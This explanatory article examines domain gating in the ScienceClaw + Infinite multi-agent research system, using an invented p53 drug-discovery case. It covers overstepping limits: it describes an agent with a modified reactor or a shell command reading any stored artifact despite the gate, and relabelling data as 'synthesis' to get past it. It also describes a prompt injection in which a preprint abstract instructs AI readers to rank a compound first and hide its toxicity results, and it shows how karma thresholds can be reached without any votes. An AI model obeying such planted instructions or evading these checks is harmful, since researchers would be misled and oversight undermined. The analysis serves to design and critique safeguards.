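# Domain gating: limiting which data AI research agents take from one another by their declared skills

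## How research agents pass data to one another

Domain gating is a rule for systems in which several AI agents do research together. It lets one agent use another's output only if that output belongs to a field in which the first agent counts as qualified. The phrase comes from ScienceClaw + Infinite, a system that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in March 2026. *Autonomous Agents Coordinating Distributed Discovery Through Emergent Artifact Exchange* (Wang, Marom and colleagues, 2026) describes ScienceClaw as the part that runs the agents and their tools, and Infinite as the platform where the agents post their findings.

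Groups of agents already contribute to laboratory science. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cites a team of agents that designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against SARS-CoV-2. Human researchers then made the nanobodies and showed that they bound variants of the virus. The roadmap also warns that contaminated data can "propagate silently through AI-driven decision chains", since agents often build on results that no person has looked at. Domain gating is one attempt to control which results an agent builds on.

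### Agents, skills and artifacts

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs tools to pursue a task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. In this loop, the model reads the result of one tool before it picks the next, so a wrong or doctored result can change everything the agent does afterwards.

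In ScienceClaw, a skill is a program that an agent can call, such as a literature search or a toxicity predictor. ScienceClaw offers more than 300 of them. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues instead use the word for bundles of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when a task requires them.

Take an invented case. A laboratory wants small molecules that might stabilise p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, when p53 carries a mutation called Y220C. Three agents work on the question:

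- The literature agent searches PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.
- The protein agent looks up protein sequences and structures.
- The chemistry agent searches databases of compounds and predicts their properties, for instance whether a molecule will pass from the blood into the brain.

Each time one of these agents runs a skill, the system stores a record of that run, called an artifact. A ScienceClaw artifact contains the skill's output, the names of the skill and the agent that ran it, and an artifact type, which is a label from a fixed vocabulary, such as `pubmed_results` or `protein_data`. It also lists its parents, which are the earlier artifacts whose contents went into the run. It includes a hash, a short code computed from the output, which no longer matches if anyone later changes the output.

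In the p53 case, the literature agent's search produces a `pubmed_results` artifact. The agent summarizes its findings and attaches a need signal, a public request for more data, asking for the mutant protein's structure. The protein agent responds by fetching a structure and storing it as `protein_data`. The chemistry agent uses that structure to rank candidate compounds, and the artifact containing the ranking lists the structure as one of its parents.

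Anyone who doubts the ranking can follow the parents back to the original database lookup. This recorded chain is the ranking's provenance. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013), which introduces the web standard for such records, defines provenance as "information about entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data", which people can use to judge how far to trust the data.

### Coordinators, messages and shared stores

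The structure could reach the chemistry agent by several routes, including through a coordinator. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent splits the user's question into parts, creates subagents to work on them, and collects their findings. A coordinator for the p53 question would decide that the chemistry agent needs the structure and send it with the assignment.

The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends heavily on the coordinator. When Anthropic's lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* that a coordinator can assign work well only if it knows accurately what each agent can do,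 which they consider unrealistic in a large system. Findings also lose detail when agents retell them, so Anthropic advises letting subagents save large outputs in outside storage and pass the coordinator a reference, which is a step towards a shared store.

Agents can also write to each other directly. The main standard for this is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google published in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. An agent on A2A publishes an agent card, a file that lists its abilities and explains how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which may open a task, and the first agent sends back the finished work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so its tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden. A2A also calls the finished work an artifact, but the definition in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*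 has fields for a name, a description and the content, with no dedicated field for parents. A chemistry agent that received the p53 structure this way would know who sent it, but would know how the sender arrived at it only if the sender chose to include that.

The remaining route is a shared store of data that many agents can read. AI researchers have built systems around such stores, called blackboards, since the 1980s. In the system described in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents communicate only through a blackboard that all of them can read and write. In Salemi and colleagues' system, a main agent posts what it needs on the board, and helper agents volunteer if they judge that they can supply it. On three data-science benchmarks, this design scored 13% to 57% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing system at solving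 the whole problem.

ScienceClaw belongs to this family. Its global index, open to all agents, lists every artifact's type, producer, parents and need signals, while the full outputs stay in each agent's local files. An agent can therefore learn that a p53 structure exists without loading the structure itself.

A coordinator, or an agent that sends a message, chooses who receives the data. When a protein agent writes a structure to a shared store, it doesn't choose a recipient, and an agent that joins the system a week later can find the record and build on it. The decision about who should use the record then falls to the agent that reads it or to a rule that the system applies. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a shift from asking "can the model retrieve this" to asking whether a particular agent should see it.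 Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey of how agents communicate, likewise conclude that blackboards need ways to manage access and limit damage from misinformation and malicious input.

Some designers restrict what agents can read so that the agents do not influence one another, since independent answers are more useful as checks on each other. In the system of Salemi and colleagues, for example, the helpers' answers go to a separate board that only the main agent can read.

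### How a bad record spreads

The most ordinary danger is unintentional error. Suppose the protein agent fetches the structure of normal p53 by mistake and labels it as the Y220C mutant. The chemistry agent then ranks compounds by how well they fit the wrong shape. Its calculations are correct, the ranking looks sound, and the next agent plans how to synthesise the top-ranked compound. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls this kind of spread "adoption", meaning that a later agent takes a false premise from the context it reuses and bases its own output on it.

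*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes cases in which the receiving agent adopts an error from those in which it corrects the error or overrides an answer that was right. A rule that limits which data agents read can prevent corrections as well as the spread of errors. If the literature agent never sees the structure, it cannot repeat the mistake, but it also cannot point out that the papers describe a different shape.

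*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents correct a mistake and go on to succeed. Most of the tasks were also general questions that the agents answered with web searches and code, which is quite different from laboratory science, and a language model did the annotation. Still, the study gives little reason to expect agents to notice an error just because the record contains evidence against it. The paper also notes that a stored item can be intact and still be wrong, which applies directly to hashes.

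The other danger is hostile content. Suppose someone posts a preprint whose abstract includes an instruction for any AI system that reads it to rank a certain compound first and leave out its toxicity results. The literature agent copies the abstract into an artifact. The chemistry agent loads the artifact as data, but its model may follow the instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. It travels along the same path as the mislabelled structure, but whatever the kind of gate, an attacker who knows the check can write the record to pass it, whereas an honest mistake passes or fails by luck.

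### Compatibility, qualification and authorization

When one agent takes up another's artifact, a system can check whether the data fit the tool, whether the receiving agent is competent to use them, or whether it is permitted to have them. People easily confuse these checks, which can give different results for the same artifact.

ScienceClaw uses schema overlap to test whether data is compatible with a tool. An artifact fits a skill if at least one of its field names matches the name of an input the skill accepts. This test takes little computation and catches gross mismatches, but it reveals little about what the data means. For example, an artifact with a DNA sequence in a field called `sequence` would fit a skill that expects a protein sequence under the same name.

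An agent is qualified to use data if it is competent to interpret them. Suppose the chemistry agent stores a prediction of 0.9 for one compound, meaning a 90% chance that the molecule crosses from the blood into the brain. The literature agent could load that number without technical trouble but, lacking the competence to interpret it, report a 90% chance that the compound is toxic. A system may call an agent qualified because someone declared its skills, a designer assigned it a role, or it passed a test.

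Authorization concerns which data an agent is permitted to use, regardless of its abilities. If a drug company shares unpublished compounds with the laboratory on condition that only the chemistry agent uses them, the protein agent may not use them, even if it could analyse them well. Margalit and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents. Their rule is that a record may appear in an agent's results only if that agent's identity entitles it to see records of that scope.

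Enforcing the rule is harder than writing it down. Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial shared memory from the company where some of them work. The service kept different customers' data apart, but within one customer's data, an agent could get a record by its identifier even if the record belonged to another agent or group. The operator fixed this during the study. Enforcement is harder still between institutions, because an agent has to act on a scientist's behalf without holding broad, long-lived credentials. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that people cite this obstacle most often when they connect agents to large research facilities.

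A system can ask more than one of these questions at once and also check provenance. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory that filters records by the permissions that apply to the current task and also scores them by their ancestry. The paper adds that this is "not automatic truth maintenance". The mislabelled p53 structure shows why that caution is needed. It is the wrong structure, but it passes all three tests because it has the right fields, the chemistry agent knows how to use protein structures, and nobody has forbidden the agent to use it.

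In ScienceClaw, domain gating "restricts cross-agent data flow to skill domains each agent is qualified in", and the system determines each agent's qualifications from the list of tools in its profile. The gate is based on competence, though people sometimes expect it to work as a permission system. It would let the protein agent use a confidential protein structure, because protein structures are its field, and it could refuse the same agent a toxicity table that anyone can download.

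## ScienceClaw: permitted data derived from an agent's tool list

ScienceClaw derives the artifact types an agent may use from a table of what each of the agent's tools produces, so it keeps no separate list of permitted data. Wang and colleagues describe this rule briefly in their Methods. Applying it by hand shows that specialist agents can merge much less of one another's data than the system's shared store might suggest.

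### From the tool list to the allowed set

Each agent has a profile file with its name, its research interests and a list of skills called `preferred_tools`. The agent's creator can pick tools individually or start from a preset for biology, chemistry, materials science or mixed work. The biology preset includes PubMed, the protein database UniProt, and BLAST, a program that finds sequences similar to a given one. The chemistry preset includes the compound databases PubChem and ChEMBL, and a tool that runs models from the Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) to predict how a drug behaves in the body.

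If a user gives ScienceClaw only a research topic, a component called the AutonomousOrchestrator has a language model specify two to five temporary agents, including their preferred tools. The model's choice of tools therefore also determines which data each agent may use.

To get from tools to data, ScienceClaw uses `SKILL_DOMAIN_MAP`, a lookup table that gives the output types of more than 200 skills. Wang and colleagues print these entries as examples:

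| Skill | What it does | Artifact types it produces |
|---|---|---|
| `pubmed`, `arxiv` | Search for papers | `pubmed_results` |
| `uniprot`, `blast` | Look up proteins, compare sequences | `protein_data`, `sequence_alignment` |
| `rdkit` | Calculates properties of molecules | `rdkit_properties` |
| `tdc` | Predicts absorption, toxicity and similar drug behaviour | `admet_prediction` |

Some of these types are broad. An arXiv search for papers on black holes and a PubMed search for p53 both produce `pubmed_results`, so the gate lets an agent that can run either search use results from the other.

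An agent's allowed set contains every type that at least one of its tools can produce, plus two types that ScienceClaw permits to everyone. If the agent's tools are t₁ to tₙ, and M(t) stands for the types that the map gives for tool t, the rule is:

allowed set = M(t₁) ∪ M(t₂) ∪ … ∪ M(tₙ) ∪ {`synthesis`, `peer_validation`}

The symbol ∪ means that the sets are pooled. The type `synthesis` marks results that combine several sources. Wang and colleagues do not define `peer_validation`, but the name suggests one agent's check of another's work. The formula applies only to agents that list at least one tool; an agent that lists none may use every type.

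### Where the check runs

The paper describes the check in two settings. The first is the collaborative session, a shared record with a topic, a list of tasks and the results so far. Agents join a session if their preferred tools match the tools it requires, and then claim tasks and add results. When an agent posts findings, a session manager checks that the type of each artifact cited in them is in the agent's allowed set. A literature agent whose only tool is `pubmed` could not cite the chemistry agent's toxicity predictions to support a finding, though it could cite any agent's literature search.

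An artifact that an agent made with a tool on its own list always passes this check, because the map puts the artifact's type in the allowed set. The outcome is less clear for unlisted tools. According to the paper, a model selects up to five skills for each investigation from all the available tools, so an agent could run an unlisted tool and might then be unable to present its own result.

The README in GitHub user Caerii's copy of the ScienceClaw repository gives a different account. In that account, `preferred_tools` limits which skills an agent can run at all, so the problem would not arise. The copy may differ from MIT's current code, but it helps clarify several points that the paper leaves open.

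The check also runs when an agent merges artifacts. The ArtifactReactor, the component through which agents respond to each other's work without a coordinator, can merge the contents of two or more compatible artifacts and run one skill on the result. It stores the output as a `synthesis` artifact and records all the originals as parents. For this multi-parent synthesis, the gate requires every parent's type to be in the merging agent's allowed set. Wang and colleagues do not say whether, if one of three parents fails, the reactor cancels the merge or continues with the other two.

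### How the reactor picks its work

The type check is one of several rules in the reactor, and most of the others are unrelated to qualification. The reactor carries out up to three reactions per run by default. It answers other agents' needs first, then merges multiple parents, then runs skills on single artifacts. An agent that can answer three open needs from other agents would therefore merge nothing in that run.

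A need signal can contain up to two requests. Each request names the artifact type wanted, a search term of at least five characters, and a reason of at least 20 characters. It can also ask for up to six variants, so that agents explore competing hypotheses in parallel. An agent cannot answer its own requests. Among the requests it can answer, the reactor gives priority to those with the highest pressure score:

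score = 2N + C + D/2 + A/5

- N is novelty, which equals 1 / (1 + the number of answers so far), so it is 1 for an unanswered request and one third after two answers.
- C is centrality, the number of similar requests for the same type of data in the investigation.
- D is depth, the number of steps from the artifact with the request back to the start of its chain.
- A is age, the logarithm of 1 plus the waiting time in minutes.

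Suppose the literature agent in the p53 case has asked for data on the Y220C mutant, and one other agent has made the same request. The request is attached to a summary one step removed from the original search and has gone unanswered for an hour. Novelty is 1, centrality is 2, depth is 1 and age, as a natural logarithm, is about 4.11. The score is 2.0 + 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.82, or about 5.3. After two answers it would fall to about 4.0.

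Popularity can outweigh novelty in this formula, because centrality has no upper limit while novelty can add at most 2.0. All else being equal, a request that five agents share and that has already been answered twice scores 2.7 points more than a new request from a single agent. A request's score also rises slowly while it waits, by about 1.2 points in the first six hours, which is the default interval between an agent's cycles.

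No term in the paper's formula for pressure depends on which agent would answer. The ScienceClaw README instead describes pressure as urgency multiplied by schema overlap and by the agent's "domain fit". Under that version, a request would score zero for an agent with no domain fit, so the ranking itself would act as a kind of gate. The two documents give different locations for the reactor's code, so they may describe different versions of the program, or the README's line may be only a loose summary.

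For artifacts that nobody has asked for, the reactor checks schema overlap by comparing the input names in a skill's help text with the artifact's top-level fields. This test can accept poor matches. The paper's sample command for the TDC tool has inputs called `smiles` (a way of writing a molecule as text), `model` and `format`. Unless the code excludes such general names, any artifact with a `format` field would count as compatible with a toxicity predictor. The test can also miss good matches, since a molecule inside a nested list has no top-level field of its own. Some skills therefore provide a fuller description of their inputs, which the reactor can use when names alone are not enough.

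The type check can catch some of these false matches. If a protein record has a field called `model`, schema overlap would accept it as input for the toxicity predictor, but the gate would stop an agent with only chemistry tools from merging it. This may also keep the record available to other agents. The reactor keeps a list of used artifacts and never reacts to the same one twice. The paper doesn't make clear whether agents share this list, but if they do, one agent's false match would remove the artifact for all of them.

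Merging can turn correct records into a wrong one, and the gate does nothing to reduce this risk. The reactor merges artifacts from oldest to newest, and where two have a field with the same name, the newer value replaces the older one. For example, one protein agent might store a correct record of the p53 mutant Y220C, with the fields `name`, `sequence` and `mutation`. Another might later store a correct record of normal p53, with only `name` and `sequence`. The merged data would then contain the normal sequence from the newer record and the label Y220C from the older one. Both records have the type `protein_data`, so any agent qualified to use one may merge them. The new artifact lists both parents, so a person could find the mistake later.

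### Three specialists and seven artifacts

The p53 laboratory can serve as a test of the whole rule. Give the literature agent `pubmed`, the protein agent `uniprot` and `blast`, and the chemistry agent `rdkit` and `tdc`. Suppose that they have stored seven artifacts between them:

- The literature agent has stored a set of search results (`pubmed_results`) and a summary of them (`synthesis`).
- The protein agent has stored a protein record (`protein_data`), a comparison of sequences (`sequence_alignment`) and a summary of both (`synthesis`).
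- The chemistry agent has stored a table of molecular properties (`rdkit_properties`) and a table of toxicity predictions (`admet_prediction`).

ScienceClaw also blocks agents from reacting to artifacts they produced themselves, to prevent loops. The allowed sets and the artifacts available for merging are then as follows:

| Agent | Allowed set | Artifacts it may merge |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | `pubmed_results`, `synthesis`, `peer_validation` | The protein agent's summary |
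| Protein | `protein_data`, `sequence_alignment`, `synthesis`, `peer_validation` | The literature agent's summary |
| Chemistry | `rdkit_properties`, `admet_prediction`, `synthesis`, `peer_validation` | The literature agent's summary and the protein agent's summary |

A merge requires at least two parents, so only the chemistry agent can do one, and only if one of its skills accepts at least one field from the two summaries. No agent can merge the data that another agent's tools produced.

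The rule against loops might be looser than this and allow an agent to combine its own artifact with one from another agent. The protein agent could then merge its protein record with the literature agent's summary, but still not with the search results, because none of its tools produces `pubmed_results`. Likewise, any specialists whose tools produce different types could merge each other's summaries and validations, but not the underlying data.

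This limit affects the ranking of compounds in the p53 case. To rank the compounds, the chemistry agent had to combine them with the protein agent's structure, which has the type `protein_data`. If the chemistry agent has only `rdkit` and `tdc`, it is not allowed to merge that artifact.

If someone added `uniprot` to the chemistry agent's list, the allowed set would include `protein_data`, and the agent could merge the protein record with the two summaries. Adding `pubmed` would also give it access to the search results. The agent would have the same language model and instructions as before, and it would never have to run either tool. In practice, listing a tool serves partly as permission to read other agents' data, whether or not it also shows competence.

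### Outputs as a guide to inputs

The problem in the example arises because the map records what each tool produces, while the gate limits what an agent consumes. Many tools consume one kind of data and produce another.

An agent whose only tool is `tdc` is the clearest example. The paper's sample command runs the tool on the text `CCO`, which represents ethanol, to predict whether the molecule crosses from the blood into the brain. The tool needs a molecule as input. Agents that run `rdkit` or search a compound database are likely to have molecules in their artifacts, but this agent's allowed set contains only `admet_prediction`, `synthesis` and `peer_validation`. If another agent stores an `rdkit_properties` artifact with a field called `smiles`, schema overlap finds a correct match, but the gate blocks the merge. The agent may merge other agents' finished toxicity predictions, which are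 useful for comparing results, but the tool cannot make a prediction from them unless they also contain the molecule.

The rule is still reasonable in that an agent that produces a certain kind of data probably has some idea of how to read it. An agent set up to run a toxicity predictor is less likely than a literature agent to mistake a 90% chance of entering the brain for a 90% chance of being toxic. On this reasoning, the allowed set is a list of data that the agent can interpret. But running a tool properly also requires understanding its inputs, which the map does not record.

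The gate can also stop an agent from merging data it requested. The README describes a need as a request for a type of data that the agent "lacks the capability to produce". Any such type is outside the agent's allowed set, unless it is one of the two exempt types or the agent lists no tools. For example, if the literature agent asks for `protein_data` and the protein agent supplies it, the gate prevents the literature agent from merging it. The data might still reach the literature agent through a function that carries answers back to the post where the request began, but the README does not specify whether that function checks types.

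How often this matters depends on how narrow the agents are. An agent with the chemistry preset has two compound databases as well as the toxicity predictor, so it can probably merge data on compounds, though the paper does not give the map's entries for those databases. A longer tool list solves the problem but weakens the gate, because an agent whose tools cover every data type is allowed to use everything.

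The tension is greater in work that spans several fields. In *Cross-domain benchmarks reveal when coordinated AI agents improve scientific inference*, Wang and Buehler (2026) use ScienceClaw to turn the properties of molecules into musical harmony. They note that a later synthesis could draw on a table of molecular properties or a table of composers' profiles. Under the rule in the March paper, an agent could merge the two tables only if its list included both a chemistry tool that produces the first type of data and a musicology tool that produces the second.

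A designer could address this by adding a second map of the types each tool accepts. The allowed set would then include both output and input types. An agent with only `tdc` could merge molecular properties but still not sequence alignments. ScienceClaw's skill registry already stores each tool's input names, but a name such as `model` does not identify an artifact type, so somebody would have to write or check the entries for more than 200 skills. The existing map would still be the right one for deciding which agents can answer a request, since an agent that promises `protein_data` has to be able to produce it.

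### Reactions with one parent

Wang and colleagues state the type check explicitly for merges, but their text is ambiguous about single artifacts. A method called `scan_available()` finds artifacts from other agents that are compatible with at least one of the agent's skills, and `can_react()` confirms that the agent has a compatible skill. The paper defines compatibility as schema overlap and does not mention types at this point. Its Methods mention domain gating only for collaborative sessions and merges, which suggests that single artifacts are not type-checked, though this is not stated outright. The README describes the reactor only as looking for artifacts compatible with the agent's "skill domain", which could mean either schema overlap or the type check.

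If the reactor does not check the type of a single parent, the agent with only `tdc` can take a table of molecular properties and run its predictions. That removes much of the problem with inputs, but an agent barred from merging a protein record could still process that record without merging it, so the gate would control only combinations. If the reactor does check single parents, the gate is more consistent, but the toxicity agent gets hardly any molecules from other agents, except through summaries.

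Answers to needs are a separate puzzle. In the paper, agents attach their requests to `synthesis` artifacts. If the answer lists that artifact as its parent, a type check would always pass, because `synthesis` is exempt. The README's example works differently:

1. Agent A publishes `pubmed_results` and asks for protein data.
2. Agent B answers with a UniProt lookup, and its new artifact lists A's search results as the parent.
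3. Agent C answers a further request with a toxicity prediction, and lists B's `protein_data` as the parent.

If B and C have only the tools the example mentions, both of these parents are outside their allowed sets. So either the agents have longer tool lists, or the reactor does not check types when it answers needs.

Leaving out the type check might be reasonable, because a request includes its own search term and B can look up the protein without using the contents of A's artifact. The parent link would then show only whose request B answered. But a person tracing the toxicity prediction back to the protein record could not tell from that link alone whether the prediction used the record.

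A component called the ArtifactMutator can also combine artifacts when it reorganises their chains. By default, if nobody has built on an artifact for more than three cycles, the mutator splits its fields between two new artifacts. It merges artifacts with a common parent if they share more than 70% of their field names. When such artifacts contain different values for the same field, it either moves one to another parent or merges them. Wang and colleagues don't describe a domain check for these operations or say what type the new artifacts have. If the mutator labels them `synthesis`, every agent may use them.

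### The exempt types and the empty list

Wang and colleagues exempt `synthesis` and `peer_validation` so that specialists can work together across fields. In the p53 example, none of the three agents could merge anything from the others without the exemption. The exemption also makes scientific sense, since a reviewer from another field can notice a mistake that specialists have missed.

The exemption also lets data bypass the gate. The literature agent may not merge the chemistry agent's `admet_prediction` artifact. But if the chemistry agent writes a summary that includes the same 0.9, the summary is a `synthesis`, so the literature agent can merge it and misread the number as before. As the paper describes it, the check covers only each parent's own type, not the types of the artifacts that went into that parent. A stricter rule could use the record of parents to check those too, but it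 would block most summaries from other fields and bring back the isolation that the exemption was meant to prevent.

This can be a sensible compromise if the summaries are good. An author who understands the data can explain that 0.9 is the chance of entering the brain, which helps an outsider more than a bare table does. But ScienceClaw's merges do not guarantee such an explanation, because the output of any skill that runs on two or more parents becomes a `synthesis`, even if it is just another table.

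The gate also depends on accurate labels. In the March paper, the hash covers an artifact's output but not its type. If someone changed the label on a toxicity table from `admet_prediction` to `synthesis`, every agent would be allowed to use the table, and the hash would still match. Wang and Buehler give a formula that hashes the whole artifact, including its metadata, which should make a changed label detectable. But their text describes hashing only the output, so it is unclear which version the program uses.

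The rule for agents with no tools is harder to defend. ScienceClaw lets such an agent use every type of data, although the formula, taken literally, would allow only the two exempt types. If someone removes tools from an agent's list one at a time, its allowed set shrinks or stays the same until the last tool is removed, and then the agent may use everything. An agent whose profile lost its list by mistake would also get full access, and nothing would appear to be broken because every check would pass.

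Some agents may have good reason to be unrestricted, such as a general assistant that writes up the whole group's work. Wang and colleagues do not explain why an empty tool list gives an agent unrestricted access. It would be safer to require an explicit setting for unrestricted access and to treat an empty list as an error. An empty list is unlikely in the usual setup because the presets come with tools.

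The map may also leave out some tools. The paper's abstract and the README both put the number of skills at more than 300, while the Methods section gives more than 200 for both the skills and the map. The lower figure may just be out of date. But if some skills are missing from the map, an agent whose only tool is one of them would get no types from its tool list. It is unclear from the paper whether ScienceClaw would restrict that agent to the exempt types or treat it as unrestricted.

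### A check that the receiving agent runs

The agent seeking the data runs the check on merges itself. Its reactor reads the agent's profile, works out the allowed set and decides whether to go ahead. The store does not check which agent is reading. According to the README, all the agents on a machine read the same index file, and their full outputs are in neighbouring folders inside one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Programs that run under the same user account can normally open each other's files, so an agent with a modified reactor, or one that can run a command to print a file, could read any artifact regardless of its type.

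Even an unmodified reactor probably opens artifacts that its agent may not use. Wang and colleagues write that it tests schema overlap on all unclaimed artifacts from other agents. That test needs field names, which are not in the index, so the reactor has to read them from the full artifact. It could avoid opening forbidden artifacts by first checking their types, which are in the index, but the paper does not give the order of the checks. Opening them is harmless for a gate based on competence as long as the language model never sees the contents, but it would be a serious flaw in a system meant to keep data confidential.

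The session manager's check is somewhat more independent, because it applies when an agent presents work to others. But the manager checks only the types of the artifacts that the agent refers to, so an agent that misunderstands a toxicity table can put the mistaken claim in its text and leave the table out of its references.

Agents also learn about each other's results by reading ordinary text. In every cycle they read posts on Infinite and record what they learn in a journal they use in later investigations. Comments there include short summaries of individual tools' results. In the README's example, a comment gives a protein's name, its length and where an enzyme cuts it. A literature agent may read this even though `protein_data` is outside its allowed set. Agents from any field can also scan the index, where each request includes a search term and a reason in free text. The paper applies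 the gate to artifacts and mentions no similar check for posts or requests.

The check can still prevent honest mistakes. A cooperative agent that runs the standard code will not merge data from a field in which it has no tools, even without a guarded store. The check also takes little computation, since it only compares a label with a short list. But it offers little protection against an agent that is faulty or following hostile instructions, because that agent would have to enforce the limit on itself.

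That may change if ScienceClaw's agents run on more than one machine, which the README describes as a planned feature. An agent on another computer could not open the files directly, so some service would have to send it the artifacts. The service could check each artifact's type against the agent's allowed set before sending it, much as Margalit and colleagues' shared memory checks an agent's identity before returning a record. The service would need a trustworthy copy of the agent's tool list, since an agent that supplied its own could add any tools it liked or send an empty list.

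## Infinite and agent cards: testing whether a declared skill is real

Even a trustworthy copy of an agent's tool list shows only what somebody put on it. ScienceClaw treats a listed tool as a sign of competence, but a listing can mean several things. If the list includes `tdc`, the toxicity predictor from the p53 case, that could mean the agent:

- has the tool, so the program works on its computer;
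- prefers the tool, so it tends to choose it over others;
- runs the tool correctly, entering the right molecule and picking a model that answers the question;
- judges the output correctly, so it knows that 0.9 is a chance of entering the brain and notices when a prediction looks doubtful.

The gate decides whether an agent may use data that others produced, so it depends on the last of these. The list is better evidence for the first. According to the ScienceClaw README, the setup program installs the software that an agent's declared tools need, although a tool can still fail if, for example, the owner never supplied a database key.

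Good judgement depends heavily on the agent's language model, which isn't on the tool list. Wang and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, and a user can switch to GPT-5.2 or Kimi-K2.5 by changing a setting. Two agents with the same list but different models may differ a lot in how well they read a toxicity table, yet the gate treats them alike. By contrast, a literature agent and a chemistry agent that run on the same model have the same underlying knowledge of chemistry. They differ in their tools, their memories and the instructions that ScienceClaw generates from their profiles.

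### Who writes the list

A person can create an agent through a setup wizard, which prompts for the agent's interests and preferred tools. That wording may lead people to list favourites, but the gate needs a list of every kind of data the agent can interpret. A person can also create a chemistry agent with one command and accept the preset. The list then reflects the developers' idea of what a chemist uses, and the owner may never have read it. Neither route requires evidence that the agent can use the tools well.

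When the AutonomousOrchestrator sets up temporary agents, a language model writes the lists:

1. The model analyses the topic and decides what expertise and tools the work needs.
2. It writes a specification for each agent, with a name, an area of expertise, preferred tools and personality traits.
3. The orchestrator creates the agents and registers them on Infinite.
4. It opens a collaborative session and fills it with tasks based on the same analysis.

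One model therefore sets the data policy in effect, because it determines which skills the work needs and which agents count as having them, and the gate enforces the result. If the model fails to list a tool, the gate may block data that the agent needs, even though no person chose to block it.

This is a reasonable way to divide up work, since the model at least takes into account what the topic requires, but it is a weak basis for calling an agent qualified, because the only evidence is the model's own output. The user supplies only the topic, and Wang and colleagues describe no step in which a person approves the lists.

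### The registration test on Infinite

Wang and colleagues write that Infinite requires an agent claiming protein-design skills to demonstrate them before it can post in the relevant communities. To register, an agent submits a proof of capability, such as the output of a particular tool. The platform verifies the proof's signature and runs checks specific to the capability. If the proof passes, the agent receives a key. When the agent logs in with that key, the server issues a signed token listing the agent's identity and capabilities, and the agent presents the token with later requests.

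The published examples suggest a much easier test. In the README for lamm-mit's *Infinite*, the platform's code repository, an agent declares three capabilities, `blast`, `pubmed` and `uniprot`, but submits a proof only for `pubmed`. The agent chooses the tool and the query ("protein folding") and sends in the result itself. SkillsMP's *infinite*, a copy of ScienceClaw's instructions for using the platform, also pairs three claims with one proof, and says that an agent registers only once.

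The sample proof is also easy to produce without any skill. In the SkillsMP example, a few lines of code send a query to PubMed's public search address and save the reply. Any program with an internet connection can do that, and one agent could submit a reply that another agent had saved. A signature identifies the agent that submitted the reply but doesn't prove that it ran the search or understood the papers. The platform's checks might be stricter than these examples. The server could repeat the search and compare the results, for instance, but neither the paper nor the README describes this.

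It is also unclear which skills a passed test verifies. Infinite's database stores verification as a single yes-or-no value for each agent. Two communities, for drug discovery and protein design, accept only verified agents. If they check only that value, an agent that proved it could search PubMed would count as verified for protein design. The token's signature shows only that Infinite issued its capability list, not that the agent passed a test for each capability. If Infinite copies all three declared capabilities into the token, two of them are untested.

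Wang and colleagues do not connect this list to the one the gate reads. The gate uses `preferred_tools`, in a profile file on the agent's own computer, while the capability list is in a token that Infinite issues. The setup program creates the profile and registers the agent, so it could send the same list to both, but the paper doesn't say that the two lists must match or that the gate ever checks the token. An owner could add `tdc` to the profile after registration, and the gate would admit more data without a new test. The gate also applies to agents that investigate without connecting to Infinite and have never taken a test.

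### What karma measures

After registration, Infinite tracks each agent's standing with two scores, karma and reputation. These sort agents into tiers:

| Tier | Karma | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | −100 or less | Nothing |
| Shadowban | −100 to −20 | Post, but the platform hides the posts |
| Probation | −20 to 50 | Post, comment and vote |
| Active | 50 to 200 | Participate fully |
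| Trusted | 200 or more, with a reputation of at least 1,000 | Moderate and create communities |

Wang and colleagues define karma as the sum of the votes an agent receives. The README from lamm-mit adds 5 points for every post and 2 for every comment, before anyone votes. It calculates reputation as follows:

reputation = karma + 10 × posts + 2 × comments + 2 × upvotes − 5 × downvotes + longevity bonus − 50 × spam incidents

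Under these rules, an agent can become Trusted without receiving any votes. After 67 posts it would have 335 karma and a reputation of at least 335 + 670 = 1,005. At one post per six-hour cycle, that takes about 17 days, provided the posts differ enough to avoid the penalties for duplicates. The thresholds for joining specialist communities are lower. Protein design requires 30 karma, which an agent could earn with 15 comments elsewhere.

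Votes carry some information, since other agents may notice poor work and vote it down, and a record built over months can reveal problems that a single test at registration would miss. But karma is one total for all fields, so points earned in materials science count towards admission to protein design. The voters may also lack the expertise to judge what they're voting on. Wang and colleagues say that karma rises with the depth of an agent's artifact chains, but the reputation formula has no term for depth, so any link would have to come through the votes. Karma can help a platform limit spam and decide who moderates, but it is poor evidence that an agent can read a toxicity table.

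### Agent cards

The A2A protocol also relies on agents' descriptions of themselves. Its *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says agents collaborate "based on declared capabilities". An agent declares its skills in its card, a public file at a fixed web address. Each entry under `skills` has a name and a description, and can include tags and sample requests. Another agent reads these entries to decide whether to send work, which is why Ghumare calls the sample requests "closer to product copy than to documentation".

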